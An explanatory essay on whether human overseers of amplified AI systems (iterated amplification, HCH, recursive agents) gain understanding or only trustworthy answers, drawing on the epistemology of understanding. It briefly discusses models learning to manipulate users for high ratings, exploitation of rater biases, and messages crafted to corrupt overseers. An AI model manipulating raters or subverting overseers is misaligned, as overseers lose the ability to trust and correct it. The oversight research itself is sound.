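# Whether human overseers of amplified AI systems gain understanding or only reliable answers

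## What an amplified system is and what its overseer does

An amplified system is a person together with many AI assistants, each of which answers part of a question. The overseer is the person who receives the combined answer and judges it or acts on it. AI safety researchers proposed such systems in the second half of the 2010s so that people could keep supervising AI models that know more than they do. The proposals left open whether the overseer would understand why an answer is right or only have good reason to rely on it. Philosophers who study knowledge have argued at length over how the two differ.

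In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2018), Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, gave the example of an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no one can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see how the machine turns out, or reject it and lose whatever the AI could achieve only through reasoning people cannot follow. Christiano wanted a way to judge such a proposal before seeing its consequences. He first said the overseer would reward the AI because "we understand that that's a good decision", and then because "we understand why it's good".

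An overseer may understand a design, having followed the physics far enough to explain why it is right. Or they may only have good grounds to trust it, for example because the system has a long record of sound designs or because independent checks found no fault. An overseer who just approves the design and hopes it is right has neither understanding nor good grounds for trust.

### Splitting a question

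To train a model on a task, developers need a way to tell good performance from bad. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) deals with tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Developers usually use a measurable substitute for the real goal, but the paper warns against optimizing a model hard for one. A model rewarded for users' reported satisfaction might learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

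Their alternative relies on decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions, answering each separately and combining the answers. Suppose a city has to choose between two transit system designs. A snap judgement would be poor, and evidence about which design serves the city better would take ten years to arrive. But a person can ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what might go wrong. They can then split the question about usefulness into which groups of riders each design serves badly and how many passengers it can carry through its bottlenecks. They can split cost into construction, upkeep and disruption, and split construction further into questions such as what comparable projects cost elsewhere.

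Someone then has to combine the answers, which requires value judgements, such as how much a shorter wait for one neighbourhood should count against a higher bill for everyone. This is why Christiano and his co-authors wanted a human in the procedure. There is no outside measure of a good answer to such a question, so the only standard is how the human picks subquestions and weighs the replies.

### Iterated amplification and HCH

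Iterated amplification turns this into a training method. It starts with a human expert H and a model X that answers at random, then repeats three steps.

1. H takes a question and poses a subquestion, which X answers. H reads the reply, poses another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer.
2. Developers train X to give that final answer directly when it sees the original question.
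3. The improved X becomes H's assistant for the next round.

At first X's replies are noise, but H can answer some questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave simple pieces to X and manage slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. As this repeats, H with X's help stays a little ahead of X alone, and X keeps learning to match H's answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the scheme as repeatedly training a model M to imitate a human who answers questions with access to M.

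Ajeya Cotra's walk-through, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the example of a personal assistant model that does the job about as well as the human who trained it, but faster and in many copies. One copy finds a time for the weekly team meeting while another orders the client's lunch and a third balances the budget. By coordinating the copies, the human makes better decisions than he or she could alone, and the next model learns to reproduce those decisions in one quick pass. Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves and then learns to predict the move the search will choose.

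Christiano and his co-authors tested the scheme on five toy problems. In one of them the model saw a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and had to say where an item x ends up after many applications of the rule. The decomposition halves the work:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

The question of where an item lands after 40 steps can be split into where it lands after 20 and where *that* item lands after another 20. Whoever coordinates the work needs to know how to halve the question, but nothing about the fortieth step. The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models that trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition procedure per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But a hard-coded algorithm played H instead of a person, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that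 the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions. The results are evidence that the training is stable and efficient, but they don't show what a human in H's role would have learned.

Training discards the decomposition, so the finished model contains no tree of subquestions and may reach its answers by a very different route from the one the human laid out. Someone who asks it to compare two transit designs gets a verdict, but has to pose subquestions themselves if they want the breakdown.

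Christiano had described the limit of this process in 2016 under the name HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. No one can build this, but Christiano offered it as the most precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment" on a question.

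Iterated amplification approaches HCH by imitating larger and larger teams. Suppose each human consults two assistants and each model imitates perfectly. The first model reproduces the work of one person, the second the work of three (a human and two assistants that each do one person's work), the third the work of seven, and the nth the work of 2ⁿ − 1. The twentieth model reproduces the work of more than a million people. Christiano did not claim to know whether practical versions would be as capable as the learning methods they use, or whether they would keep reflecting the human's judgement.

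### Decomposition without a human coordinator

Since then, decomposition has become ordinary engineering, usually without a human coordinator. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model to launch copies of itself on subtasks it devised. Those copies could launch more copies, up to ten levels deep. Each copy earned a reward for succeeding at its own task and, in some settings, a bonus that grew with the share of its delegated subtasks that succeeded. An exact check determined success where one was available. For other tasks, such as answering questions about very long transcripts of role-playing games, another AI model judged the copies' work.

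Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, gave the model more of the judging. Their model writes a weighted list of success criteria for each subtask before delegating it, and a fresh run of the same model later scores the result against the list. An outside check still scores the overall task, and a verifier or judge helps train the model to write good criteria. The paper describes this kind of recursive delegation as the design behind frontier coding and research agents. In the 2018 scheme, the human conveyed the standard for a good answer by choosing the subquestions, whereas here the model chooses them and writes much of the standard, and the person who asked sees the final result.

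The oversight proposals are less widely used. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists iterated amplification among the proposed ways of using AI to extend human judgement. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production. So a typical overseer today does not divide up the work and may not know how the system divides it.

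### Deciding and scoring

Overseers do two jobs that are easy to confuse. One is to use an answer to make a decision, as when the city picks a transit design or the laboratory builds the accelerator. The other is to score answers so that a model can learn from the scores. In that case nobody has to build the accelerator, and the answer matters only through its effect on the model.

An overseer deciding what to do with an answer can wait, ask a further question, or build a smaller version. After the decision, they have to deal with its consequences, such as a contractor reporting that the magnets in the design are no longer sold, or a resident asking why her district lost its station. An overseer who saw why the design was right can often handle these right away, while one who only had good grounds to trust it has to take each new question back to the system and trust it again. How much of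 a disadvantage this is depends on whether the system is still available and is as reliable on the new question as on the old one.

Much present-day work is done this way. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its research and development, on a scale where leading means that the AI completes most of a task while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work.

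Scoring is different because a score conveys little of what the overseer understands. It may be only a number, or a preference for one answer over another. If two people give identical scores to identical answers, one because they follow the physics and the other because they have a reliable test, the models that learn from them will be the same, other things being equal. For training, then, understanding is a means to accurate scores, and anything else that produces equally accurate scores would do as well. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) builds this into its definition of amplified oversight. The aim is feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the reasons behind an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. This sets a standard for the feedback without requiring that any human actually reach that understanding.

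Errors also have different effects in the two jobs. A bad decision spoils one transit system, whereas a consistent scoring mistake teaches the model something false about what people want, which it then applies everywhere. The DeepMind paper gives a modest example: models that learn to predict human ratings tend to favour longer answers over better ones. An overseer who does not understand the subject has fewer ways to notice that a model has begun to exploit a weakness like this. Accurate scores do not by definition require understanding, but understanding may in practice be one of the better ways to keep them accurate.

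How the overseer trains the model also matters. In the 2018 experiments the model imitated the combined answer, so the overseer's role was to set an example. Christiano and his co-authors expected that many later applications would instead use the human and assistants as a judge, whose ratings the model learns to maximise. An overseer who sets the example has put the answer together from its pieces and has handled at least the top layer of reasons, whereas a judge rates an answer it did not produce, which training may have shaped to win approval.

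In the interview, Christiano said he expected the human's role to become "kind of minimal" by the end of training, with copies of the model doing the overseeing. The DeepMind paper leaves open what form human involvement takes. Even if copies of the model do all the scoring, someone still has to decide whether to build the accelerator.

### What there is to understand

An overseer of the accelerator project could try to understand the physics of particle beams, which is the subject of the answer. They could try to understand how the system produced the answer: which subquestions it asked, which replies it relied on and what checks it ran. Or they could try to understand the AI system itself, including what its training has made it likely to do and where it tends to fail.

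People can have any of these without the others. A physicist who found the design on a desk might follow every line without knowing that an AI had produced it. A project manager might know that several copies of the model had calculated the magnet strengths separately and agreed, but be unable to follow any of the calculations. The manager does understand something about the process, and that gives them good grounds to trust the design. Knowledge of the system can also provide such grounds, but seeing why the design is right requires the physicist's kind of understanding.

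In iterated amplification, a human and assistants first answer a question by breaking it into subquestions, and a record of those subquestions shows how they reached the answer. Developers then train a model to give such answers in one pass, without the tree of subquestions. For the trained model, the record describes only how developers made the training data, so an overseer who wants to know how the model reached a particular answer has to look inside the model.

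Bodkin and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a working standard that distinguishes such objects of understanding. They propose oral examinations in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors, without AI help. The group must show deep understanding of the design, the implementation's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the findings. Its members can pool their knowledge, so long as some responsible human understands each key aspect. For the internals of models and the root causes of their behaviour, the group's understanding need not exceed the level that prevails in the industry. This last requirement concerns the model under study, which may not be the one that did the work, so it fits an overseer's position only loosely. But both are large neural networks, and what researchers cannot explain about one they generally cannot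 explain about the other. If such a low requirement is realistic, an overseer who cannot follow the subject will have to base most of their trust on the process and the system's record, since few people can yet offer much understanding of the system itself.

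## What understanding is and how it differs from knowledge

The physicist who can follow every line of the accelerator design knows that it will work. The project manager, who relies only on the agreement between separate calculations, may know it too. On the traditional account, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have good grounds for believing it. The manager can meet all three conditions, so the physicist's advantage must be something other than knowledge that the design will work.

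Understanding concerns how things are connected, whereas knowledge can come in isolated pieces. Someone can know that it is raining and have no idea why. Even understanding why a coffee cup spilled involves connecting the spill to the knee that jostled the table. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, took a renewed interest in understanding at the end of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). The idea is much older, and the Greek word *epistêmê*, usually translated as "knowledge", may be closer to "understanding" in Plato and Aristotle.

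Perhaps the manager could come to understand the design as well as the physicist does by learning one more fact, such as that it works because the magnets are strong enough to hold the beam in its ring. Whether that would be enough depends partly on whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, a view Hannon calls reductionism in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*. On the simplest version, which goes back to Aristotle, understanding why your eyes are watering is just knowing that they are watering because you are chopping onions. Most philosophers of science have accepted some version of reductionism, while epistemologists are divided.

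### Structures and skills

In *Recovering Understanding*, Zagzebski (2001) argued that people understand structures, such as a car, a piece of music, a person's character or a network of causes. Someone who understands a car sees how its parts relate to one another and to the whole. They may hold these relations in mind as a picture or diagram, and Zagzebski thought single sentences could not capture them.

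She also tied understanding to skill, which she called by the Greek word *technê*. In her view, understanding a fact of astronomy means being able to explain how it fits with the rest of astronomy, and only someone who has mastered the astronomer's craft can do that. "One gains understanding by knowing how to do something well," she wrote. She made an exception for very easy cases, such as understanding a stop sign.

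Tsai (2014), in *Technê and Understanding*, found a gap in this argument. Skill at archery enables someone to hit the target, but not to explain archery. Tsai concluded that understanding comes from a separate ability to explain the skill. Running an amplified system is also a skill. An overseer may become very good at posing subquestions, noticing when replies conflict and getting sound designs out of the system, and still be unable to explain why any of the designs is sound.

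### Whether people can tell that they understand

Zagzebski made a bolder claim, that understanding is transparent to the person who has it. People can know something without knowing that they know it, she wrote, but "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". If understanding consists in seeing connections, it is natural to think that the person must be aware of those connections. An overseer could find out whether they understood an answer just by reflecting on it, if Zagzebski is right.

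Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replied with the example of a broken refrigerator. You notice that the light inside is off and the air is warm, find the cord unplugged, and think you understand why the refrigerator stopped. But if it short-circuited and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire, you don't understand why it stopped, although everything seems to you just as it would if you did. Even the weaker claim that you understand that refrigerators need electricity is a claim about how the world works, and reflection alone cannot show that it is true.

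In Zagzebski's account, the practices in which people learn their skills guard against this by also helping them find and correct mistakes. Grimm answered that astrology is a practice too, and that it might seem just as well confirmed to those inside it. He allowed that some understanding, perhaps of concepts, may be transparent. But he seems right about the physical world, which most of an accelerator design concerns. Psychologists have also found that people overrate their understanding of everyday things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frank Keil's work on how people think they know how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are often badly wrong. So an overseer's feeling of having understood is weak evidence that they have, and it is better to look at what they can do.

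### The Comanche reader

In the chapter *Knowledge and Understanding*, Kvanvig (2003) accepted that what a person understands has to be true. He thought understanding otherwise depends only on what goes on in the person's mind. In his view, to understand is to see how the parts of a large body of information fit together, including which parts explain which others.

Knowledge also requires that the person isn't right merely by luck. Someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Epistemologists call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used similar ones in 1963 to show that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Philosophers have argued since then about which kinds of luck to rule out.

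Kvanvig's own example is a person who reads a history of the Comanche, a Native American people of the southern plains. Everything the reader takes from the book is true. *The Key Characteristics of Understanding and the Nature of its Value* (Gordon, 2008) describes the reader as also able to answer all the relevant questions correctly. But most other books on the subject are full of errors, and the reader could easily have picked up one of those.

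Many epistemologists would say that this reader doesn't know why the Comanche dominated the plains. Kvanvig thinks the reader still understands why, even though the understanding came by luck. If someone can understand a thing without knowing it, understanding is not a kind of knowledge. Kvanvig later went further, arguing that a reader could understand the subject even from a book full of errors, if the reader's dyslexia happened to turn those errors into truths.

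Grimm objected that the Comanche example doesn't specify where the luck comes in. The book may be a bad source, for instance. Suppose its author claims that the Comanche won because their barter economy made people cunning and competitive, but bases this on a single case without checking for other causes. Even if the claim happens to be true, the author doesn't understand why the Comanche won, so it is hard to see how a reader could come to understand it from the book.

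DePaul and Grimm (2007), in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge*, describe a reporter who invents a football match report in which the United States beats Italy because the Italian goalkeeper slips in the mud. By chance, that is exactly what happened. A reader who trusts the report sees how the slip led to the goal. But this reader would have accepted any other invented goal just as readily, so DePaul and Grimm deny that the reader understands why the United States won.

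The book may instead be a good source in bad surroundings, written by a careful expert but shelved among worthless books. Grimm thinks the reader may well understand in this case, but may well have knowledge too. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random and only one book gives the right capital of Austria. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they usually name the one whose book gave Vienna, although that child was lucky to get it. Grimm adds that we become less sure the child knows if the child has already believed twenty books of falsehoods. But he thinks our confidence in a person's understanding drops in the same way, which fits the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

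Duncan Pritchard also separates luck in the source from luck in the world around it, but he draws a different conclusion. He thinks a source that is right only by accident, like the invented match report, provides neither knowledge nor understanding, while luck in the surroundings, which he calls environmental luck, prevents only knowledge. Gordon explains Pritchard's reasoning with an archer who skillfully hits a target, unaware that force fields protect all the others. The archer could easily have missed, but the hit is still an achievement, and Pritchard thinks of understanding as an achievement of the mind. If you ask the one reliable witness among many misleading ones why your house burned down, and learn that the wiring was faulty, then on Pritchard's view you understand why it burned down but don't know why.

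| | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable source in reliable surroundings | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding |
| Reliable source among unreliable ones | Understanding only | Understanding only | Both or neither, depending on the case |
| Unreliable source that happens to be right | Understanding only | Neither | Neither |

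The football case is a serious problem for Kvanvig, because the reader would have believed whatever the reporter made up. The middle row is harder to settle, and Grimm's own examples support different answers. In one of them, a visitor to a blacksmith's shop sees a hammer shatter a chestnut and correctly concludes that the blow broke it. The smith normally heats the anvil and times his swing so that the hammer touches each chestnut just as the heat bursts it, but today he forgot to heat the anvil. Grimm denies that the visitor understands why the chestnut broke, since the same conclusion would have been wrong on almost any other day. Yet the visitor saw a real hammer blow in misleading surroundings, much as the Comanche reader found an accurate book among inaccurate ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments on how people judge such cases have given only mixed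 support to the view that understanding is compatible with luck.

### What the dispute means for an overseer

Suppose a laboratory happens to pick the only one of several AI systems that is reliable on beam physics. The overseer works through its explanation of a design and comes to see how the parts depend on one another. Kvanvig and Pritchard would say that the overseer understands the design. Grimm might agree, but he would then say that the overseer also knows why the design works. So a lucky choice of system need not prevent understanding. But if the system made up an explanation that happens to be correct, only Kvanvig would say that the overseer understands the design.

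The overseer can't tell these situations apart by thinking harder about the explanation, because it reads the same in both. They need other evidence, such as the source's record on earlier designs or a separate calculation. A false explanation can also be coherent, so even on Kvanvig's account the overseer needs some evidence that this one is true. Someone who follows the physics can therefore still use the kind of evidence the manager relies on.

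A sound accelerator design works even if the overseer accepted it by luck, but an overseer who trusts the same lucky source about the next design will probably get a false explanation. An overseer who grasps the physics has some protection, because they can compare an explanation's consequences with many other things they know, whereas the football fan had nothing to compare the goalkeeper's slip with. If they would have noticed most false explanations, they aren't right merely by luck when they accept a true one.

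### Grasp as an ability

Grasp is the mental hold on reasons or connections supposed to separate understanding from merely accepting true statements. Grimm illustrates it with his 1991 Volkswagen. None of the gauges work, and a mechanic tells him that the cause is a bad ignition switch. He now has an excellent reason to believe this, but he has no idea how a switch could disable the gauges.

Accepting more facts on someone's word may not produce understanding. Grimm writes that you can "pile up assents as high as you like without getting a grasping". For example, a student can accept a teacher's word that a theorem holds because one element is divisible by another, then accept the teacher's account of why the divisibility matters, and so on, without seeing how the theorem depends on the divisibility.

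He suggests that the missing piece is the ability to say what would happen if things were different, an idea he takes from the philosopher of science James Woodward. Someone who grasps how one thing depends on another can say how the first would change if the second did. The philosopher Brian Skyrms described this as wiggling one variable and anticipating which others will wiggle. The manager has heard that the magnets hold the beam in its ring but can't say what would happen if one lost a twentieth of its strength, whereas the physicist can at least begin to work it out.

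This creates a difficulty for reductionism. If believing something only means agreeing that it is true, and knowledge is a kind of belief, then knowledge doesn't seem to include grasp. Grimm answers that some beliefs involve more than agreement. One child may accept that 2 + 2 = 4 because a teacher said so, while another sees that it could not be otherwise. Both know it, but only the second child's knowledge includes this kind of seeing. In the same way, Grimm says, a person can believe in a connection by grasping it. He can therefore hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge without agreeing that the manager needs only one more fact.

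Other reductionists doubt that grasp distinguishes understanding from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes arguments by Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, you know that a traffic light is red only if you would have noticed had it been green. That seems true, but noticing a change is less demanding than predicting its effects. An overseer of the transit project may need to predict what would happen at a junction if the light stuck on green.

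Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2015), spelled out the abilities in more detail. On her account, someone who understands why something is so can, in the right circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in their own words;
- draw the conclusion from the reason;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case from a similar reason;
- give the right reason when they start from the conclusion;
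- give the right reason for a similar conclusion.

A person can accept on someone's word that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to people in great need, yet have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. Someone who understands the claim can also draw conclusions from the same duty about other cases, such as taking in refugees. Hills calls this having "cognitive control" over the relationship between reason and conclusion.

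Unlike Grimm, Hills rejects reductionism. She imagines that you read a sound history of Napoleon's career, conclude that he was a great general and can explain why. Then a teacher you trust tells you he wasn't. The teacher says this only out of dislike for Napoleon, but you don't know that, and you ignore the warning. Hills thinks that you still understand why he was a great general but no longer know why, because you ignored what looked like good evidence. Hannon doesn't share this intuition. He suggests that you may only think you understand, and notes that Hills herself admits it sounds wrong to say that someone understands why a thing is so but doesn't know why.

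An overseer could easily end up in this position. They may correctly follow the argument for a design, and then a second AI system, which they have good reason to trust, may report a flaw that isn't there. The overseer can still explain the design and answer questions about it, so they have lost none of the abilities on Hills's list. But approving the design before looking into the warning would be reckless, so being able to explain an answer does not always justify acting on it.

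*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a reductionist reply to Hills, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that her list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Such experience might also matter in the transit decision, since a person who has waited for a late bus every winter morning may know something about the burden of waiting that they could not learn through inference.

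### Simplifications that are not true

Kvanvig and Grimm both require the content of understanding to be true. Catherine Elgin thinks this requirement would exclude much of the best science. As Grimm describes her position, understanding sometimes comes precisely from simplifications that depart from the truth. The ideal gas model, for example, treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but a student who uses the model can understand why squeezing a gas at constant temperature raises its pressure.

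In 2007 Elgin defined understanding as a grasp of a comprehensive body of information that is grounded in fact, responds properly to evidence and lets a person draw significant inferences, argue and perhaps act. The body of information must fit the facts as a whole, but parts of it can be false. Hannon reports that Elgin also replaces belief with acceptance, which means using a claim as a premise without necessarily feeling it to be true. A student can therefore reason from the ideal gas model while knowing that molecules take up space.

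Grimm leaves the reply from philosophers who insist on truth to Michael Strevens, who argues that a good simplification is false only about things that make no difference to what is being explained. If the size of molecules hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas, treating them as points shows that their size doesn't matter here. Someone who reads the model this way needn't believe anything false.

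On either view, a person has to know something about where the simplification stops working. The ideal gas model, for example, becomes inaccurate when a gas is dense or close to becoming liquid. An amplified system will often have to simplify a design to explain it to an overseer who couldn't follow the full calculation, and the overseer can still come to understand the design this way. But suppose the system describes the magnets as identical, and the overseer has to decide how many can safely fail. If some magnets matter far more than others, the simplification leaves out information the overseer needs for that decision.

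### A test in four questions

These philosophers disagree about luck, truth and knowledge, but agree much more about what people who understand something can usually do. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Can the overseer explain the answer in their own words?
2. Can they say what would change it?
3. Can they apply the reasons to a new case?
4. Can they spot a bad reason?

The abilities to explain the answer and to apply its reasons elsewhere come from Hills's list, and the ability to say what would change the answer comes from Grimm's account of grasp. The ability to spot a bad reason reflects Elgin's requirement that understanding respond to evidence. The football fan lacked this ability, since he would have believed any story about the goal.

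The overseer has to answer without the system's help, or the test may measure only how well the system explains things. The examples should also be new to them, because people can memorise an explanation along with the usual replies to questions about it. An overseer who explains an answer poorly may still understand it. Tsai discusses a model of skill by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus in which experts see what to do without applying rules, and such experts may be unable to put their reasons into words. An invented explanation can happen to be right, so even an overseer who does well on every question needs some evidence that the source is reliable.

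People can pass each part of the test to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose the system recommends a proton accelerator in a ring 27 kilometres round, made up of 18 kilometres of bends and 9 kilometres of straight sections. It explains that the ring has to be this large because stronger magnets aren't available. The radius of a bend is

r = p / (qB)

where p is the momentum of a particle, q its electric charge and B the strength of the magnetic field. The manager explains correctly that fast protons are hard to turn, so the available magnets can bend their path only gently. If the magnets were twice as strong, the manager says, the ring would be half as long. An engineer on the project points out that only the bends would shrink, from 18 kilometres to 9. With the same straight sections, the ring would still be 18 kilometres round. The manager has the direction of the change right but not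 its size.

Someone then adds a bad reason to the explanation, saying that a large ring also gives the protons a longer run-up. The manager finds this plausible. The engineer objects that the beam gains its energy in short accelerating sections that it passes through on every lap, so a longer lap gives it no extra push.

The laboratory then considers using electrons with a seventieth of the protons' momentum. The engineer applies the formula and concludes that the bends could be a seventieth as long. The physicist sees that this won't work, because electrons lose far more energy than protons when magnets bend their path. If the proton machine is one of the largest, the electrons would radiate away all their energy within one lap of such a tight ring, so the magnets' strength no longer determines how large the ring must be. But the physicist might have to ask a specialist in superconducting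 wire why no one can yet build stronger magnets.

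## What reaches the overseer at the top of a decomposition

The manager, the engineer and the physicist in the accelerator example all had the system's explanation. An overseer at the top of a decomposition may have much less information. People or models at lower levels do most of the reading and calculation, and each passes up a short answer instead of the material they worked on.

### A 1,000-page contract

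Suppose the city has chosen a transit design, and the builder sends it a contract of 1,000 pages, or 500,000 words. The overseer, an official, would need about 33 hours to read it at 250 words a minute. She instead gives ten pages each to 100 readers, who may be people or copies of a model. Each reader returns a 100-word report. Ten middle readers then condense ten reports each into 100 words, and the overseer reads the results, which total 1,000 words, or 0.2 per cent of the contract's length.

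She wants to know how much the city could recover if the builder's negligence floods a tunnel. A liability clause on page 700 requires the builder to pay for "all Losses" that its negligence causes, up to $200 million. But a definition on page 40 limits "Losses" to the cost of repairs. If a flood costs the city $30 million in repairs and $90 million in lost fares, the builder owes only the $30 million.

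The reader of pages 691 to 700 reports that the builder pays for all losses due to its negligence, up to $200 million. The reader of pages 31 to 40 has to summarize sixty definitions in 100 words, and writes only that these pages define the main terms. The first middle reader omits that sentence to make room for the construction schedule. The overseer concludes that the city would recover $120 million. Each report is a fair summary of what its writer saw, so checking each one against its source would probably not expose the mistake.

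In this arrangement, readers rarely see information from distant parts of the contract together. The 100 pieces form 4,950 pairs, and each first-level reader sees only one piece. Each of the ten middle readers sees reports on ten pieces, which form 45 pairs, so together they cover 450. Only the overseer can compare the pieces in the other 4,500 pairs, including the pair with the definition and the liability clause. The reports that reach the overseer contain an average of ten words about each ten-page piece.

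The overseer does badly on the four-part test, which asks whether she can explain the answer, say what would change it, apply the reasons to a new case and spot a bad reason. She can explain her answer fluently, but the explanation is false. She thinks the sum depends on the $200 million cap and on proof of negligence, and doesn't mention the definition. If the builder's software error closed the line for a month without damaging anything, she would expect the builder to pay for the lost fares, although the city would get nothing. If a colleague argued that the city could cancel its own insurance against lost fares because the builder bears that risk, nothing she believes would give her a reason to object.

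Better instructions could correct the answer without giving the overseer full understanding. Suppose an assistant first collects all the definitions, and every reader uses the list to write defined terms out in full. The overseer then learns that the builder pays only for repairs, and she gets the tunnel, the software error and the insurance right. But she still doesn't know that the answer depends on page 40. If the builder's lawyers later offer to "tidy up" the definitions, she can't tell that changing one of them could be worth $90 million to the city.

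### Asking questions down the tree

Now suppose the overseer can send questions back down. She asks what counts as a loss, and the reader of page 700 replies that the word is capitalised but not defined on those pages. She asks all the readers whether their pages define it, and one sends her the definition from page 40. After reading perhaps 100 more words, she can explain the right answer, say which change to the contract would alter it, deal with the software error and reject the argument about insurance. She now understands the answer to her question, though she has read far less than 1 per cent of the contract.

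But she had to think of the question. A lawyer knows that a capitalised word in a contract probably has a special meaning. A transport engineer may not, and even a lawyer could miss the cue if the report she receives puts "losses" in lower case. Checking everything would be impractical. Comparing all 4,950 pairs at a minute each would take more than 82 hours, over twice as long as reading the contract. She could delegate the comparisons, but then someone would have to condense thousands of findings for her. Some clauses will also depend on three places at once, and 100 pieces form 161,700 sets of three.

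There is some evidence that people who are free to investigate often fail to look in the right place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code, participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they did produce. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An overseer who has asked several sensible questions about a contract might feel equally sure of her answer whether or not any of them led to page 40.

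### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

Each of the contract readers gets 5,000 words, or about 20 minutes of reading. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), by the AI safety researcher William Saunders, calls people in this position high-bandwidth overseers. They have between 15 minutes and a day, and can look at as much of the input as that time allows. Saunders uses "overseer" for the human at any point in the tree, since each of them takes in a question, delegates parts of it and uses the replies. For him, the main question about the high-bandwidth version is whether people can divide hard problems into such small pieces, such as whether someone could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't know the material and have 15 minutes each.

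A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a limited set, but they can forward longer texts to copies of themselves without reading them. For the contract, such an overseer might ask "Does [A] define [B]?" without reading the page that A stands for or the term that B stands for.

Saunders worked out roughly how long a message could be if the set contained 10⁸ (100 million) or 10³⁰ possible messages:

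| Kind of message | 10⁸ possible messages | 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The first row is easy to check, since there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ two-word phrases. More words fit in the second row because ordinary English is fairly predictable.

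Christiano's essay *Universality and security amplification* introduces the two numbers for security reasons. Christiano worried about "attacks", messages that make a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Saunders adds blackmail. Extra copies of the person offer no protection, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade all of them, and a corrupted copy can pass it on. Christiano proposes breaking every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

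Christiano based his estimate of how simple that would have to be on how many messages people could test. Someone who tries a new message every 30 seconds during working hours can test about 200,000 a year, so ten people can test 2 million. If they look for dangerous messages instead of picking at random, he expected them to find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often, so their 2 million trials might be worth 100 million random ones. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ messages containing no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

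This protection also keeps people from knowing what they are working on. In Christiano's example, someone asked when [A] happened can't tell whether the larger question is about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. In the most basic form of his analysis, a subquestion counts as simpler only if it reveals little about the original question. If each question has 16 subquestions, a person who sees one of them should have no more than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original.

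Subquestions that look harmless individually can together produce a harmful action. Christiano and Saunders both discuss a system that first asks what the user's values are and then which action is best by those values. The resulting action is optimised for what may be a mistaken picture of the user's values. Whoever chooses the subquestions therefore has to know in advance that this division is unsafe, because nobody who answers only one of them will notice.

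### The lookup-table argument

If an overseer can receive only 100 million different messages, someone could record the overseer's response to each one in a lookup table. The table could then replace the overseer exactly, as long as the overseer always responds to a given message in the same way. At 200,000 messages a year, making the table would take 500 years of work, which a large organisation could divide among its staff. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could perform a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

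In practice, the argument doesn't apply to the contract readers. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20,000 possible texts of 5,000 words. Most are nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to list in any table.

If lookup tables, which understand nothing, could replace every low-bandwidth overseer without changing the answers, then the answers don't depend on anyone's understanding while the system runs. A human overseer may fully understand each short question, but someone who sees seven words at a time never has the definition on page 40, the clause on page 700 and the flooded tunnel in view together, so they can't grasp how one bears on the others. The same limit applies at the top of the tree, where the overseer can receive the answer "repair costs only" but not a page of reasons for it.

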